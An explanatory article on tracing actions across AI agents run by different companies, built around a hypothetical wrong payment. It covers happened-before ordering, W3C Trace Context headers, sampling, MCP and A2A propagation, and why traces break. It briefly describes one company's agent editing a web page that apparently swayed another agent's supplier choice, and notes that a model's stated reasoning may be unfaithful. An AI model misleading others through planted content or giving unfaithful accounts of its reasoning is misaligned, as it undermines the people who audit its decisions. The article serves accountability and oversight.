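# End-to-end tracing of actions across independently operated AI systems

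## What tracing across organizations requires

End-to-end tracing means following one request through every computer system that acts on it, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. It is easiest inside one company, where the same engineers control every system and every record. It is much harder when the systems are AI agents operated by different companies. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling tools or messaging other systems. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect companies' agents to deal more and more with the agents of their customers and suppliers. They describe a resulting failure, the "broken attribution chain", in which agents from different organizations interact and nobody can join the records across the organizational boundary.

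### A payment to the wrong supplier

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks company A's assistant to reorder a machine part. The assistant passes the task to a purchasing agent at company B. B's agent calls company C's parts catalogue, which runs as a tool server (a program that offers functions or data to agents). C's server then calls company D's payment API (an interface through which one program calls another), and D pays the wrong supplier. Before placing the order, B's agent had also read a public web page about suppliers of the part, and an agent of company E had edited that page.

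On its way from A to D, the task passes three times from systems that one organization controls to systems that another controls. The table illustrates what each company's log might hold by default, though real defaults depend on the software and its settings.

| Company | Log would probably hold | Log would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| A (assistant) | The customer's words, the message to B, B's confirmation | The pages B's agent read and the tools it called |
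| B (purchasing agent) | A's message, the address of each page read, the call to C and C's reply | The customer's own words, the editor of the page, C's call to D |
| C (catalogue tool server) | B's credential, the part number, the supplier's name, the call to D | The customer behind the order, B's reason for naming this supplier |
| D (payment API) | C's credential, the amount, the payee's account, the time | Any mention of A or B, the purpose of the payment |
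| E (agent that edited the page) | The text of the edit and its time | Any sign that B's agent read the page |

Most of these records are log entries, which are timestamped messages that a program writes when something happens. OpenTelemetry, an open project that supplies tracing software, says in its *Observability primer* that log entries usually lack context, such as where a call came from. D's entry would show a sum, an account and a time, but no reference to the order that led to them.

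A span records one operation's start, end and identifier. It also points to the operation that called it by recording that operation's identifier. A trace is the set of all spans that descend from one initial request and share a common identifier. If A, B, C and D all produced spans in one trace, an investigator could follow the pointers from the payment back to C's call, then to B's order, then to the customer's request. E's edit would still be missing, because E's agent was not working on that request.

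The edit does belong in the order's provenance, the record of what produced the order, from what inputs, and under whose responsibility. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly argues that while conventional tracing reconstructs the path of a request across services, a trace of an agent should reconstruct the path of a decision, including the prompts, retrieved text, tool calls and delegations that led to it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. The page may have influenced B's agent to choose the wrong supplier without providing good evidence for that choice.

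### Order, responsibility and cause

People may use these records to find out what happened in what order, who was responsible, or what caused the harm. A record that is enough to answer one of these questions may not be enough to answer the others.

A complete trace from A to D establishes the order of the calls, but it may not show whether the customer allowed B to choose a new supplier or only to buy again from the old one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agents' audit logs, uses a dispute of this kind as one of its motivating cases. Two organizations disagree about whether an action was authorized, so the record must bind "who asked whom" across the boundary between them. The W3C's PROV model, one of the standard vocabularies for this, has a relation for acting on another's behalf.

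*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of how agents obtain and use permissions, describes calls that come from a known system with a valid credential and pass every formal check, but that nobody can connect to a task a human approved. D's payment could easily be such a call. The review cites an industry survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. That figure is probably rough, but a company that cannot trace actions within its own systems is unlikely to trace them across organizations.

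Reid and colleagues distinguish finding the agent that caused an outcome from finding the person or organization that authorized that agent. They give three ways the search for a cause can fail. The record may have gaps, the record may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm arose from many actions that were each reasonable. For example, E's edit may have been an honest update, B's agent may have had fair grounds to trust the page, and C may have been right to pay whomever B named. Better records help with the first two problems. In the third case, Reid and colleagues think one can attribute the harm only to the participating agents together.

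### Happened-before

The standard treatment of order comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, observed that when computers communicate by messages, it is sometimes impossible to say which of two events occurred first. He therefore defined order without using clocks. Call each program that does one thing after another a process. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, in these cases:

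1. Both events belong to the same process, and a comes first.
2. Event a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
3. Some event c connects them, so that a → c and c → b.

If neither event happened before the other, the two are concurrent.

The example includes three events: E's agent saves its edit, B's agent sends the order to C, and D pays. B's agent sent the order before D paid. The sending precedes C's receipt of the order (rule 2), which precedes C's call to D (rule 1). That call precedes D's receipt of it (rule 2), which precedes the payment (rule 1). Rule 3 connects these steps, placing the first before the last.

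Whether the edit can be placed before the order and the payment depends on which events anyone recorded. If the records cover only A to D, no chain connects the edit to either event, so it counts as concurrent with both. If the records also cover the web server that hosts the page, a chain appears: E's agent sends the edit to the server, the server later sends the page to B's agent, and B's agent then places the order. Lamport described the same problem using a person who issues a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who issues a second request there. The system may rank the second request ahead of the first because it has no record of the call.

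*Causality is Graphically Simple* (2020) uses the term "internal causality" for the relations that a system can track by itself. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) connects the limit on what a system can track to errors in tracing tools that watch only the points where calls enter and leave a service. Some of these tools report dependencies that do not exist, and others miss real ones.

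Even a perfect ordering of events identifies only possible causes. Lamport reads a → b as meaning that it is "possible for event a to causally affect event b". If B's agent read forty pages before it placed the order, all forty readings happened before the payment, and most of them probably changed nothing. The relation is more useful for ruling out causes. Suppose E's agent edited the page again after B's agent had fetched it for the last time, and no other message carried the new text onward. No chain then runs from the second edit to the payment, so the second edit cannot have contributed. To show that the earlier edit was an actual cause, an investigator would have to establish something like whether D would have paid the right supplier without it, which an ordered list of events does not show.

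### The case for explicit provenance

In the position paper *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can assign responsibility for harms of this kind without much better records. They say the harm often comes from a combination of parts that each passed its own safety check. Nobody designed the combination, so each party can blame another. In their view, existing records are built around failures of single components, so they are too coarse to follow a causal chain through several parties, and they become useful only after the damage. They want provenance that measures each party's contribution, ties it to verified records and to what the party knew, and is available while someone can still intervene.

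They define the causal contribution of a party p as a difference between two probabilities:

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here ω is the harm, τ is the sequence of states and actions that led to it, and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralized. For example, suppose the wrong payment had a probability of 0.6 given everything that happened, but would have had a probability of 0.1 if E's agent had left the page alone. E's contribution would then be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

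On this account, a party is responsible only if it contributed to the harm and a reasonably informed actor in its role should have foreseen that harm. This standard stops a company from excusing itself by documenting nothing. If E had no reason to expect purchasing agents to act on the page, its share of responsibility drops to zero despite its contribution of 0.5. Any share that no party carries falls to institutions, such as standards bodies or certifiers, that could have closed the gap and did not.

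The argument for keeping records is stronger than the claim that records make responsibility computable. κ requires a probability for a course of events that never occurred, and Hu and colleagues call it a theoretical anchor rather than something anyone observes directly. They trained monitors to warn, partway through a run, that an agent was about to fail its task, and the monitors beat random guessing on four benchmarks. But predicting a failure does not measure one party's part in it, and the tests did not use records held separately by rival companies.

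Hu and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that such records are expensive, which favours large firms and may slow useful deployment. They reply that distrust holds deployment back more than cost does. The second is that parties with different values will contest any division of blame. They propose that each field set the weights openly, so that people can see and dispute them.

Hu and colleagues call explicit provenance the necessary condition for responsible agentic AI, but they concede that a list of who built and ran each component would identify the responsible parties without it. Reid and colleagues suggest that organizations can attach accountability in advance to roles, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves its actions. A and B could agree, for example, that B bears the loss from any misdirected payment. Someone would still have to join the records to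 find out whose system needs repair.

### Conditions for a joined trace

A joined trace is a single account of a chain of events, assembled from the records of several organizations. To build one for the payment, an investigator needs a join key, a record at every hop, comparable clocks, records that still exist, and access to them.

A join key is a value that two parties' records share, so the records can be matched. An order number might work as the join key between A and B, but D may never see it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that every agent-to-agent call leave an audit record containing identifiers for the whole workflow, the current operation, and the operation that called it, as well as both agents' identities, the permissions they used, and the outcome. Nothing obliges C or D to follow this recommendation. The W3C's Trace Context standard already gives services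 a common format for passing along some of these identifiers.

If C keeps no record of the call, nothing links B's order to D's payment. Even if every company keeps a record, those records may omit necessary details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that intermediate agents can discard or summarize the original task, so an instruction such as "same supplier as last time" could be lost at B while every company's log looks complete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organizations. In the example, B comes closest to that role, but it cannot control what D logs.

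Clocks matter most where no identifier links two events, as with E's edit and the visit of B's agent to the page. Lamport put the rate error of a typical crystal-controlled clock at no more than one part in a million. That is up to 0.086 seconds a day, so two clocks that err in opposite directions could differ by about 5 seconds after a month without correction. He also showed that timestamps never place an effect before its cause as long as ε/(1 − r) ≤ μ, where ε is the largest difference between two clocks, r is their largest rate error and μ is a lower bound on the time a message takes. Since r is tiny, the clocks must agree to within roughly the time of the fastest message, which is about 50 milliseconds for a call that takes 50 milliseconds.

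Lamport's logical clock is a counter that each process increases between events and attaches to its messages. When a process receives a message, it advances its own counter past the attached number if it isn't already higher. A cause therefore always has a lower number than its effect, although a lower number does not prove that one event caused another. The scheme works only if every company in the chain takes part.

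A complete trace lasts only as long as the shortest retention period in the chain. If C deletes its logs after two weeks and the customer notices the error after a month, the trace breaks at C. Organizations can have good reasons to delete logs early, though. *Agent-Native Applications* recommends support for redaction and retention limits because these records can contain sensitive content.

The same sensitivity makes logs hard to access. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a complete log may contain the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, personal data it retrieved and details of its credentials, which makes the log attractive to attackers. D might hold the entry A needs and have good reasons not to share it.

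An investigator who has all of this still has to check whether the records are true. Each company writes its own, and after a wrong payment each has a stake in what they show. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore calls for records that a neutral third party can verify without trusting either operator. Such records seem to be rare so far. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agent traces and related subjects and found little reporting of traces with protection against tampering, though they chose the works by following citations and do not claim to have covered the field. Reid and colleagues recommend that each participant cryptographically sign the record of its own agents' actions. They note that B's signature would prove that B has committed itself to that version of events, but not that its agent did what the record shows.

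## How trace identifiers pass between services, agents and tools

Engineers already have a standard way to link records from every system in a chain. The first system generates a random identifier, and each system passes it on with the requests it sends. Two early designs were X-Trace (2007) and Google's Dapper (2010). Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, credit X-Trace with carrying trace data across different protocols, and Dapper with showing that tracing could reconstruct the paths of requests through large services with little overhead.

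Vendors of tracing tools each chose their own format for trace identifiers, which caused trouble when a request passed from one vendor's tool to another's. The W3C, a standards body for the web, responded with *Trace Context* (2021), a common format that defines two HTTP headers (short labelled fields sent with a web request) called traceparent and tracestate.

### The traceparent header

When A's assistant passes the order to B, its request could carry this line:

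```
traceparent: 00-7c1e09b4d25f4a8e93b6a0d14e7f5c28-a14f7c20e85b9d36-01
```

| Field | Value | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | 8 bits | The version of the header format |
| Trace ID | `7c1e09b4d25f4a8e93b6a0d14e7f5c28` | 128 bits | The whole trace, the same at every hop |
| Parent ID | `a14f7c20e85b9d36` | 64 bits | The caller's span, different at every hop |
| Flags | `01` | 8 bits | Here, that the caller has probably recorded its span |

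Trace IDs don't need a central issuer, because random 128-bit numbers almost never collide. Among n random IDs, the chance that any two match is about n²/2¹²⁹. For a million billion traces, that is about one in 700 million. This assumes honest callers. The W3C warns that an attacker could forge matching IDs to make the records unusable.

The current standard is Level 1, which became a W3C Recommendation in February 2020 and received editorial updates in November 2021. Level 2 adds a flag that lets a caller declare that part of its trace ID is random. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) lists Level 2 as a Candidate Recommendation, a stage before final approval, with completion expected by the end of 2025. The group seems to have missed that date, since a digest of its activity from W3C (2026) shows members still closing questions in late April, including whether the new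 flag requires a new version number. W3C's *Trace Context Level 3* is only an editor's draft.

### The order's path from A to D

A's software starts a span for the customer's request by creating a trace ID and a span ID. It writes both into the traceparent header of its request to B, a step called injection. B's software reads the header (extraction) and starts a child span with the same trace ID, a new span ID, and A's span ID recorded as its parent. When B calls C, it puts its own span ID in the header's parent field. C and D repeat the procedure.

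The table shows the result with one span per company. Real tools often record two spans for each call, one at each end. The span IDs in the table begin with the company's letter to make them easier to follow, but real span IDs should be random.

| Company | Its span ID | Parent ID it stores | traceparent it sends onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `a14f7c20e85b9d36` | none | `00-7c1e09b4d25f4a8e93b6a0d14e7f5c28-a14f7c20e85b9d36-01` |
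| B | `b62e01d9374fa8c5` | `a14f7c20e85b9d36` | `00-7c1e09b4d25f4a8e93b6a0d14e7f5c28-b62e01d9374fa8c5-01` |
| C | `c9807be4125da63f` | `b62e01d9374fa8c5` | `00-7c1e09b4d25f4a8e93b6a0d14e7f5c28-c9807be4125da63f-01` |
| D | `d37a56f0c41e892b` | `c9807be4125da63f` | none |

When an operation ends, the company's software exports the span to a database for traces. To rebuild the tree, a program collects every span with the trace ID `7c1e…5c28` and takes the one without a parent as the root. It then places each remaining span under the span whose ID matches its parent ID, so it doesn't need to compare clocks.

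Inside one company, all spans usually go to the same database, so an engineer can see the tree within seconds. Companies A to D would each export to a database they chose themselves. The header would give them a common join key, but none of them would have the tree until someone gathered the four spans.

Parent IDs can also show that a span is missing. If C forwards the context with its own span ID but exports nothing, D's span points to a parent that nobody can find. The shared trace ID still links the payment to the order, and the unmatched parent ID shows a gap between B and D. C's absence is harder to notice if it forwards B's header unchanged, as the W3C allows for proxies and other services that only pass requests through. D then records B's span as its parent, and the tree looks complete without C.

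If a damaged header leaves the receiver unable to parse the version or contains an invalid trace ID, the receiver starts a new trace and does not pass on the old identifier. Some receivers also replace valid identifiers on purpose.

### tracestate and baggage

The traceparent header has no room for data that only one vendor's tool understands, so the second header, tracestate, carries that. It is a list of up to 32 entries, each with a key for a tracing system and a value that other systems treat as opaque. Suppose A and C use a tracing tool called Alder, and B uses one called Birch. C would receive something like this:

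```
tracestate: birch=b62e01d9374fa8c5,alder=k3Zt9
```

The newest entry is on the left. C's tool can use the entry that its vendor, Alder, added at A to find A's span, even if B's span is in a database that Alder cannot read. Each tracing system keeps only one entry, so Alder would overwrite its old value when it adds C's position. Long lists may also lose entries, because the W3C only recommends that systems forward at least 512 characters.

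A third header, baggage, carries any values the application's developers choose to send. W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) defines its format and treats it as independent of tracing, so a company could use baggage without recording any spans. B could add `order=PO-88141` to give D an order number it might never otherwise receive. Someone would still have to program D's software to copy the number into its log.

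A system that follows the specification must forward all the baggage it receives if there are no more than 64 entries and 8,192 bytes. Above either limit, it may drop entries, and the specification does not define which ones. A greater concern for tracing across independent operators is that the W3C describes baggage as mainly a way to inform other systems "within the same trust-boundary". It advises application owners to keep confidential data out of baggage or to keep baggage out of requests that cross such boundaries. A random order number might be harmless to include, unlike a customer's name.

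### Sampling

Recording every request can use too many resources at high load, so many services keep only a fraction of their traces. If A, B, C and D each independently kept a random 1% of requests, all four would keep the same request only once in 100 million (0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸). The sampled flag, in the last field of traceparent, lets A make the choice once. If the others follow it, about one order in 100 leaves a complete trace.

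The W3C makes the flag only a recommendation because the caller may abuse it or have a bug, or the receiver may be under heavier load. For example, an attacker who set the flag on every request could run up D's storage bill.

The random flag in Level 2 supports another method, in which companies reach the same choice without relying on the caller's decision. Sundaram, an editor of the baggage specification, explains that the flag guarantees at least the right-most 7 bytes (56 bits) of the trace ID to be random, so later systems can use them for sampling. For example, a company that wants to keep a fraction p of traces could treat those 56 bits as a number R and keep the trace if

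R < p × 2⁵⁶

A company that keeps 10% of traces would then keep every trace that a company with a 1% rate keeps. If the four companies set rates of 10%, 10%, 1% and 5%, they would hold complete traces for 1% of orders, the lowest of the four rates. If each company instead chose which traces to keep independently, they would hold complete traces for one order in 200,000, the product of the rates.

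Even a 1% sampling rate is poor for settling disputes, since a given wrong payment would have a 99% chance of leaving no complete trace. Some tools wait until a request ends, then decide whether to keep its trace based on the request's duration or result. That helps engineers find crashes and slow calls, but it might not help here, because every call in the example succeeded at normal speed and only the payee was wrong. A company that expects disputes would probably have to keep every trace that ends in a payment.

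### Links between traces

A span has at most one parent, which becomes a problem when several requests merge. Suppose C collects orders all day and sends D one request containing 20 payments. No single order is the parent of that request. OpenTelemetry handles such cases with span links, which let a span list the trace IDs and span IDs of any number of other spans, including spans in other traces. C could start a new trace for the batch and link it to all 20 orders.

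However, the links stay in C's record. The traceparent header holds one trace ID and one parent ID, so D would receive only the batch's identifiers. An investigator starting from D's payment would need C's span to find out which customer's order the payment belonged to.

### How MCP carries the identifiers

B calls C through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where HTTP headers are not always available. A tool server may run on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages with it through a local pipe, which has no headers, so trace identifiers need another way to pass between them. Even over HTTP, a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Metadata/headers for RPC messages* pointed out that MCP could send many independent messages in a single request, so a header could not describe each one. This is now less of a problem for calls to a tool server, because the transport rules of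 the Model Context Protocol (2026) require a client to send each message as a new HTTP request.

The W3C has left that solution to others. According to its charter, the tracing group dropped work on carrying trace context over other protocols when it renewed its mandate in 2025. MCP's answer is a proposal known as SEP-414, which Cole (2025), in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions*, wrote to record what several tools were already doing. They put the values inside the message, in a field called `_meta`. B's call to C might look like this, leaving out the protocol version and some other required details:

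```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "order_part",
    "arguments": { "part": "HX-204", "supplier": "supplier-31" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e09b4d25f4a8e93b6a0d14e7f5c28-b62e01d9374fa8c5-01",
      "baggage": "order=PO-88141"
    }
  }
}
```

Keys in `_meta` normally begin with a prefix based on a domain name, to prevent clashes. SEP-414 makes an exception for `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Cole argues that without fixed names, one developer might write `traceparent` while another looked for `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, and the trace would break between them.

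The Model Context Protocol changelog (2026) lists SEP-414, a proposal on trace context, among the minor changes in the release of 28 July 2026. The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a more ambitious use, in which a trace could start in the user's application, pass through the tool server and whatever that server calls, and appear as a single tree. But the proposal only fixes the names and formats for those who choose to send trace context, so an implementation can comply with MCP and ignore any trace context it receives.

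The same release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the session ID header, another possible join key that both sides of a connection could have logged, because the protocol itself no longer keeps sessions. An application that needs to remember something between calls now passes an explicit handle as an argument. The trace ID may therefore be the easiest shared value for B and C to rely on.

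Support depends on the software development kit (SDK), the library a company uses to build its client or server. According to Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry* page, the official Python SDK injects the context on the client and extracts it on the server without extra code, provided that both sides run the SDK. Kludex (2026) added this feature in *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests*, which the maintainers merged on 31 March 2026. The SDK records spans only if the user also sets up OpenTelemetry, so a company can run the new version and still keep no trace. For the SDK's 1.x versions, the documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes patching private parts of the library to join server spans to the client's trace, whereas the 2.x versions propagate the context themselves.

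Cole also lists the C# SDK among the existing implementations. For TypeScript, the list includes an add-on called OpenInference but no support in the SDK itself. A change written for the Ruby SDK lets a client attach the three values and passes them unchanged to the server's code, but the developer has to write the code that creates the spans. If nobody at C writes that code, the trace ID reaches C and goes no further.

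A related proposal, SEP-2028, would forward values from `_meta` to HTTP headers, which could help gateways and monitoring tools that read headers but not message bodies. Its status is less clear than that of SEP-414, whose final text links to SEP-2028 only as a pull request (a proposed change). The protocol already does something similar for routing. Since July 2026, HTTP requests must repeat the method and tool name in headers, and servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match.

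### Tracing between agents over A2A

Agent A passes its task to agent B through Agent2Agent (A2A), where the ordinary HTTP headers are usually enough. The A2A specification recommends W3C Trace Context for tracing between agents. According to Openlayer, a monitoring vendor, A2A's SDKs run over HTTP, so the calling agent can inject the traceparent header and the receiving agent can read it. The Python SDK has built-in tracing, while the JavaScript SDK relies on OpenTelemetry's general HTTP tools. *Tracing Remote Agents*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, describes the same method for joining the two agents' spans.

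Openlayer's description assumes that both agents send their spans to the same service. If they don't, A and B could both follow the A2A guidance fully and still see only their own spans.

A2A also allows extensions, which an agent declares in its Agent Card, a file that describes the agent's abilities. Google's *A2A Extensions* presents a Traceability Extension as already in use. *A2A 可追溯性扩展*, a third-party guide in Chinese by MILO, describes it as a standalone tracing system that divides a task into nested steps and records measures such as delay, cost and token use (tokens are the units of text that a model processes).

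Anyone may publish an extension, and a company called Aion has published a different one that is also named Traceability. It standardizes how clients send the W3C headers and baggage to servers, which should not return trace context in their responses. If A and B used it, B would learn A's span ID but A would not learn B's, so A would have to give B the trace ID and ask what happened to its order.

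One customer conversation can also produce several traces, for example if the customer asks for a price and orders an hour later. An instrumentation module that Cisco describes uses baggage to send a session ID from one A2A agent to the next. An investigator could use that ID to find the earlier trace, if both companies had stored it.

### What an agent's span records

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for naming the contents of a span, so that tools from different vendors can read each other's records. Its conventions for AI agents cover operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. A span typically holds the name of the agent or tool, the model, the number of tokens, the start and end times, and any error.

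Prompts, system instructions, model responses, tool arguments and tool results are optional, partly because they can be large and sensitive. According to *OpenTelemetry Integration for A2A*, the Java SDK for A2A also makes recording the contents of requests and responses optional, though it creates spans for all the protocol's methods. With the optional fields off, B's span would show that its purchasing agent ran `order_part` on C's server in 0.8 seconds without an error, but not which supplier the agent named, which is what an investigator would most want to know.

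B's reasons for choosing that supplier are even harder to recover. A span can contain a model's reasoning only if the model's provider returns it and B stores it. Even then, the text may not faithfully describe why the model made its choice.

The attribute names may change. OpenObserve, another monitoring vendor, reports that OpenTelemetry has merged its conventions for MCP but still labels them as in development. The conventions use `gen_ai.tool.name` for a tool's name, and OpenObserve warns developers against `mcp.tool.name`, which the conventions do not define. If B used one attribute and C the other, a search by tool name might find only one system's record of the call.

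What a program reports can also differ from what happened. Wong and Chen point out that a span may record an agent's request to run a command without showing that the command ran. Similarly, D's span might record that D sent an instruction to a bank, but only the bank's record would show whether the money moved.

### Missing spans and inference from timing

Traces often break even where a single company controls every service. The W3C charter attributes this to services losing the context or restarting the trace. Small failure rates add up over long paths. If a request passes through 20 services and each forwards the context correctly 99% of the time, the original trace ID reaches the end of the path in about 82% of cases (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Real failures are probably less evenly spread, since a single service without tracing can break every trace that passes through it.

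When the identifiers are missing, an investigator can try to infer the links from timing. If C waits for D's answer before it replies to B, D's work must begin and end while C is still handling the order. The investigator can therefore compare the times when C began and finished each order with the times when D received each payment request. If C was handling only one order when a request arrived, the request was probably for that order.

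This works well only when traffic is light. If orders arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and C takes w seconds over each, the chance that C was handling no other order at that moment is

P = e^(−λw)

With one order every ten seconds and a handling time of half a second, P is about 95%. With two orders per second, it falls to 37%. If C's and D's clocks may differ by up to 5 seconds in either direction, the period to search grows from half a second to 10.5 seconds, and P falls to about 35% even at the lower rate. An amount or a part number in both logs would narrow the choice, but less so for round prices and common parts.

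Wong and Chen studied a similar problem on a single machine, where their software tries to match the commands that an agent reports with the processes that the operating system observes. They consider it unsafe to match the two by timestamp alone when several agents or programs run at once, because this could attribute one agent's actions to another. Their optional matching program therefore links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits, and it labels the link as inferred.

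In their tests, the program abstained when it found several candidates, but when the true process was missing from the record, it could find a single wrong candidate and accept it as unique. The same could happen with D's payment. If C's log had lost the customer's order but kept another from the same second, the other order would look like a perfect match.

Closer observation can reduce such gaps, but it can also slow the workloads being observed. Wong and Chen's portable collector lengthened the median running time of three test workloads by 62% to 409%. Because it takes samples at intervals, it can also miss a process that starts and ends between two samples. A trace ID adds 32 characters to a request. If every system forwards it unchanged, nobody has to guess which order a payment belongs to.

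## Where traces break between organizations

A trace from company A to company D passes through three handoffs, and any of the four companies can break it. Some breaks come from faults or missing software. Others are deliberate, because an identifier that helps an investigator can also help an attacker or expose a customer.

### Five ways to lose the trail

Suppose C reads the trace ID that B sent but calls D without passing it on. D's software finds no traceparent header, so it creates a new trace ID, as the W3C specifies. D's span then has no parent, and the payment looks like the start of a new request.

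C might instead replace B's trace ID as soon as the order arrives. A and B would then share the old ID, while C and D would share the new one. Each pair's spans would form a tree that looks complete, and nothing in either tree would point to the other unless C recorded the ID it replaced.

Even if the identifier reaches D, D may ignore the sampled flag and not record the payment's span. C would then lose the ability to troubleshoot every request it recorded, the benefit that the W3C describes for callers of an online service.

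D might also record the span but not share it. This is probably the easiest failure to repair, because if D later agrees to search its records for the trace ID, the span can still be joined to the rest of the trace.

Finally, C may not record traces at all. Even if its software forwards B's header, the trace will lack C's part of the order, and an investigator will have to work from whatever ordinary logs C keeps.

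### Gateways and pooled connections

B may reach C through a gateway, a program that checks and routes requests. According to IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration*, ContextForge, a gateway for MCP, reads the caller's traceparent header, records its own spans, and normally passes the trace context on to the tool server. It can also reuse a pool of open connections across requests, which IBM says makes calls 10 to 20 times faster. However, the gateway doesn't send trace context to the tool server over pooled connections.

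IBM's reason is that the MCP software library sets a connection's headers only when it opens the connection. If the gateway put the trace ID of A's order in those headers, every later order on the same connection would carry it, and C would attach other customers' orders to A's trace. A missing identifier seems better than a false one, which could lead an investigator to blame the wrong company. SEP-414, which puts the identifiers inside each MCP message, could avoid the problem if gateways adopted it for pooled connections.

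Operators may have trouble telling which behaviour their system has. IBM's documentation calls pooling the default, but its code sample uses the pool only when no trace is active.

The gateway accepts only the baggage keys that its operator has listed, and by default it forwards none of them. The order number that B put in baggage would stop at the gateway, even on a connection that carries the trace ID.

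### Why a careful operator breaks the trace

B's tracing software may add a traceparent header to every web request B sends, including the one that fetches the public page about suppliers. Whoever runs that website then learns the order's trace ID and could send requests with the same ID to D, making unrelated payments appear in the order's trace. The header has no signature, so D could not detect the forgery from the header alone.

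An attacker who abuses the sampled flag could overwhelm D's systems as well as raise its storage bill, even without a real trace ID. The W3C suggests that services limit how much they record, or treat authenticated and unauthenticated callers differently. *secure OTel*, a guide for the rippled software project, recommends that the gateway delete both trace headers from public traffic and generate a new trace ID.

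A trace ID can also let a service link facts that a customer expected to stay separate. Suppose A asks D to verify the customer's identity before passing the order to B. C later sends D the payment request without the customer's name but with the same trace ID, so D can work out who is buying the part. The W3C acknowledges this kind of correlation and calls the privacy concerns about traceparent "theoretical rather than practical". When Nick Doty reviewed the specification's privacy text in 2020, he quoted that sentence among his concerns and noted that the text left some countermeasures unspecified or discouraged them. His concerns seem to apply more strongly to agents, since a single task may lead an agent to contact dozens of services under one trace ID.

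Trace headers can also disclose how a company's systems work. According to the W3C, tracestate may reveal the version of a caller's monitoring software, which could help someone plan a larger attack. The IETF's *RESTCONF Trace Context Headers* (2026), a draft standard for managing network equipment, warns that unauthorized parties could use the headers to infer a map of a managed network.

For these reasons, the W3C lets a service restart the trace but asks vendors to keep restarts to a minimum. For instance, it suggests restarting only for authentication requests to or from external services.

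AWS's *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions* is stricter. It lists generating new trace IDs at each agent boundary as an anti-pattern, because investigators can then no longer link related actions. The advice makes sense for a company that runs all the agents itself. But C does not control the identifiers that B sends, so it must weigh the value of a joined trace against the risk of trusting those identifiers.

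### What software does by default

Most tools that document how they handle a caller's trace continue it by default. Elastic's *trace context propagation* documents three settings for this in Elastic's tracing software, and mhlidd (2025) added a similar choice to Datadog's tracing library.

| Software | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic tracing agents | Continue the caller's trace | Always restart, or restart only if the caller does not use an Elastic agent |
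| Datadog's library (mhlidd) | Continue the caller's trace and baggage | Restart with a link to the caller's trace, or ignore the caller's context |
| ContextForge (IBM) | Continue the caller's trace, but send no context over pooled connections | Turn pooling off |
| AgentCore (AWS) | Pass trace context between agents without extra code | None described |

The option to restart traces only for callers without an Elastic agent addresses a common nuisance between companies. If B sends its spans to a different database, C's engineers see orders whose parent spans they cannot find. Restarting gives them a trace with no missing parents, but also removes the shared ID an investigator would need.

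Elastic says that OpenTelemetry has no equivalent feature. OpenTelemetry's Go library for web servers comes close, because a developer can mark an endpoint as public so that each outside request starts a new trace. Honeycomb's *Trace Propagation and Public API Endpoints in .NET* shows how to ignore all incoming trace headers, which the company considers fine for a service with only public endpoints, and D's payment API might well be one. So the trace may break at D even if the tracing library has a permissive default, because D's engineers or its gateway may override it.

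### Agents that stay opaque

Even when every header arrives, A may learn little about what B did. The A2A protocol treats agents as opaque to each other. They cooperate using the abilities they advertise and the messages they exchange, and don't have to reveal their memory, plans or tools. This lets B protect its trade secrets and replace a tool without telling A.

The principle limits what A can expect in a trace. A can record the task it sent, the status updates it received, the final answer and the time of each. B's visit to the public page, its calls to a language model and its order to C all count as internal work, which includes the decision that mattered most in the wrong payment.

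B can follow A2A without sending A anything about B's internal steps. B may still choose to disclose them, and an A2A extension could define how. Customers who need those details would have to ask for them in the contract.

### The odds of an unbroken chain

Let p be the probability that a handoff keeps the trace ID. If handoffs succeed or fail independently, the ID survives a chain of n handoffs with probability

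P = pⁿ

With p = 0.9, the three handoffs from A to D keep the ID in about 73% of cases, and a chain of five handoffs keeps it in about 59%. Keeping it in 90% of cases over five handoffs would require each handoff to succeed about 98% of the time.

An unbroken ID is useful only if the companies also store their spans. A chain of five handoffs involves six companies. If each handoff preserves the ID 90% of the time and each company keeps its span 90% of the time, all independently, the chance of a complete trace is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%.

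But real failures are often not independent. Suppose all five handoffs use the same gateway software, and the same 10% of orders trigger a fault at every handoff. The ID survives for 90% of orders. If each handoff instead fails for a different 10%, the ID survives for only 50%. So when each of five handoffs succeeds 90% of the time, the overall success rate can be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

The disputed orders may also be unusual. If B's agent orders from a new supplier whose server has no tracing, the order is both riskier and harder to follow, so the average tracing rate for routine orders would overstate the chance of tracing it.

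### Clock differences and deleted records

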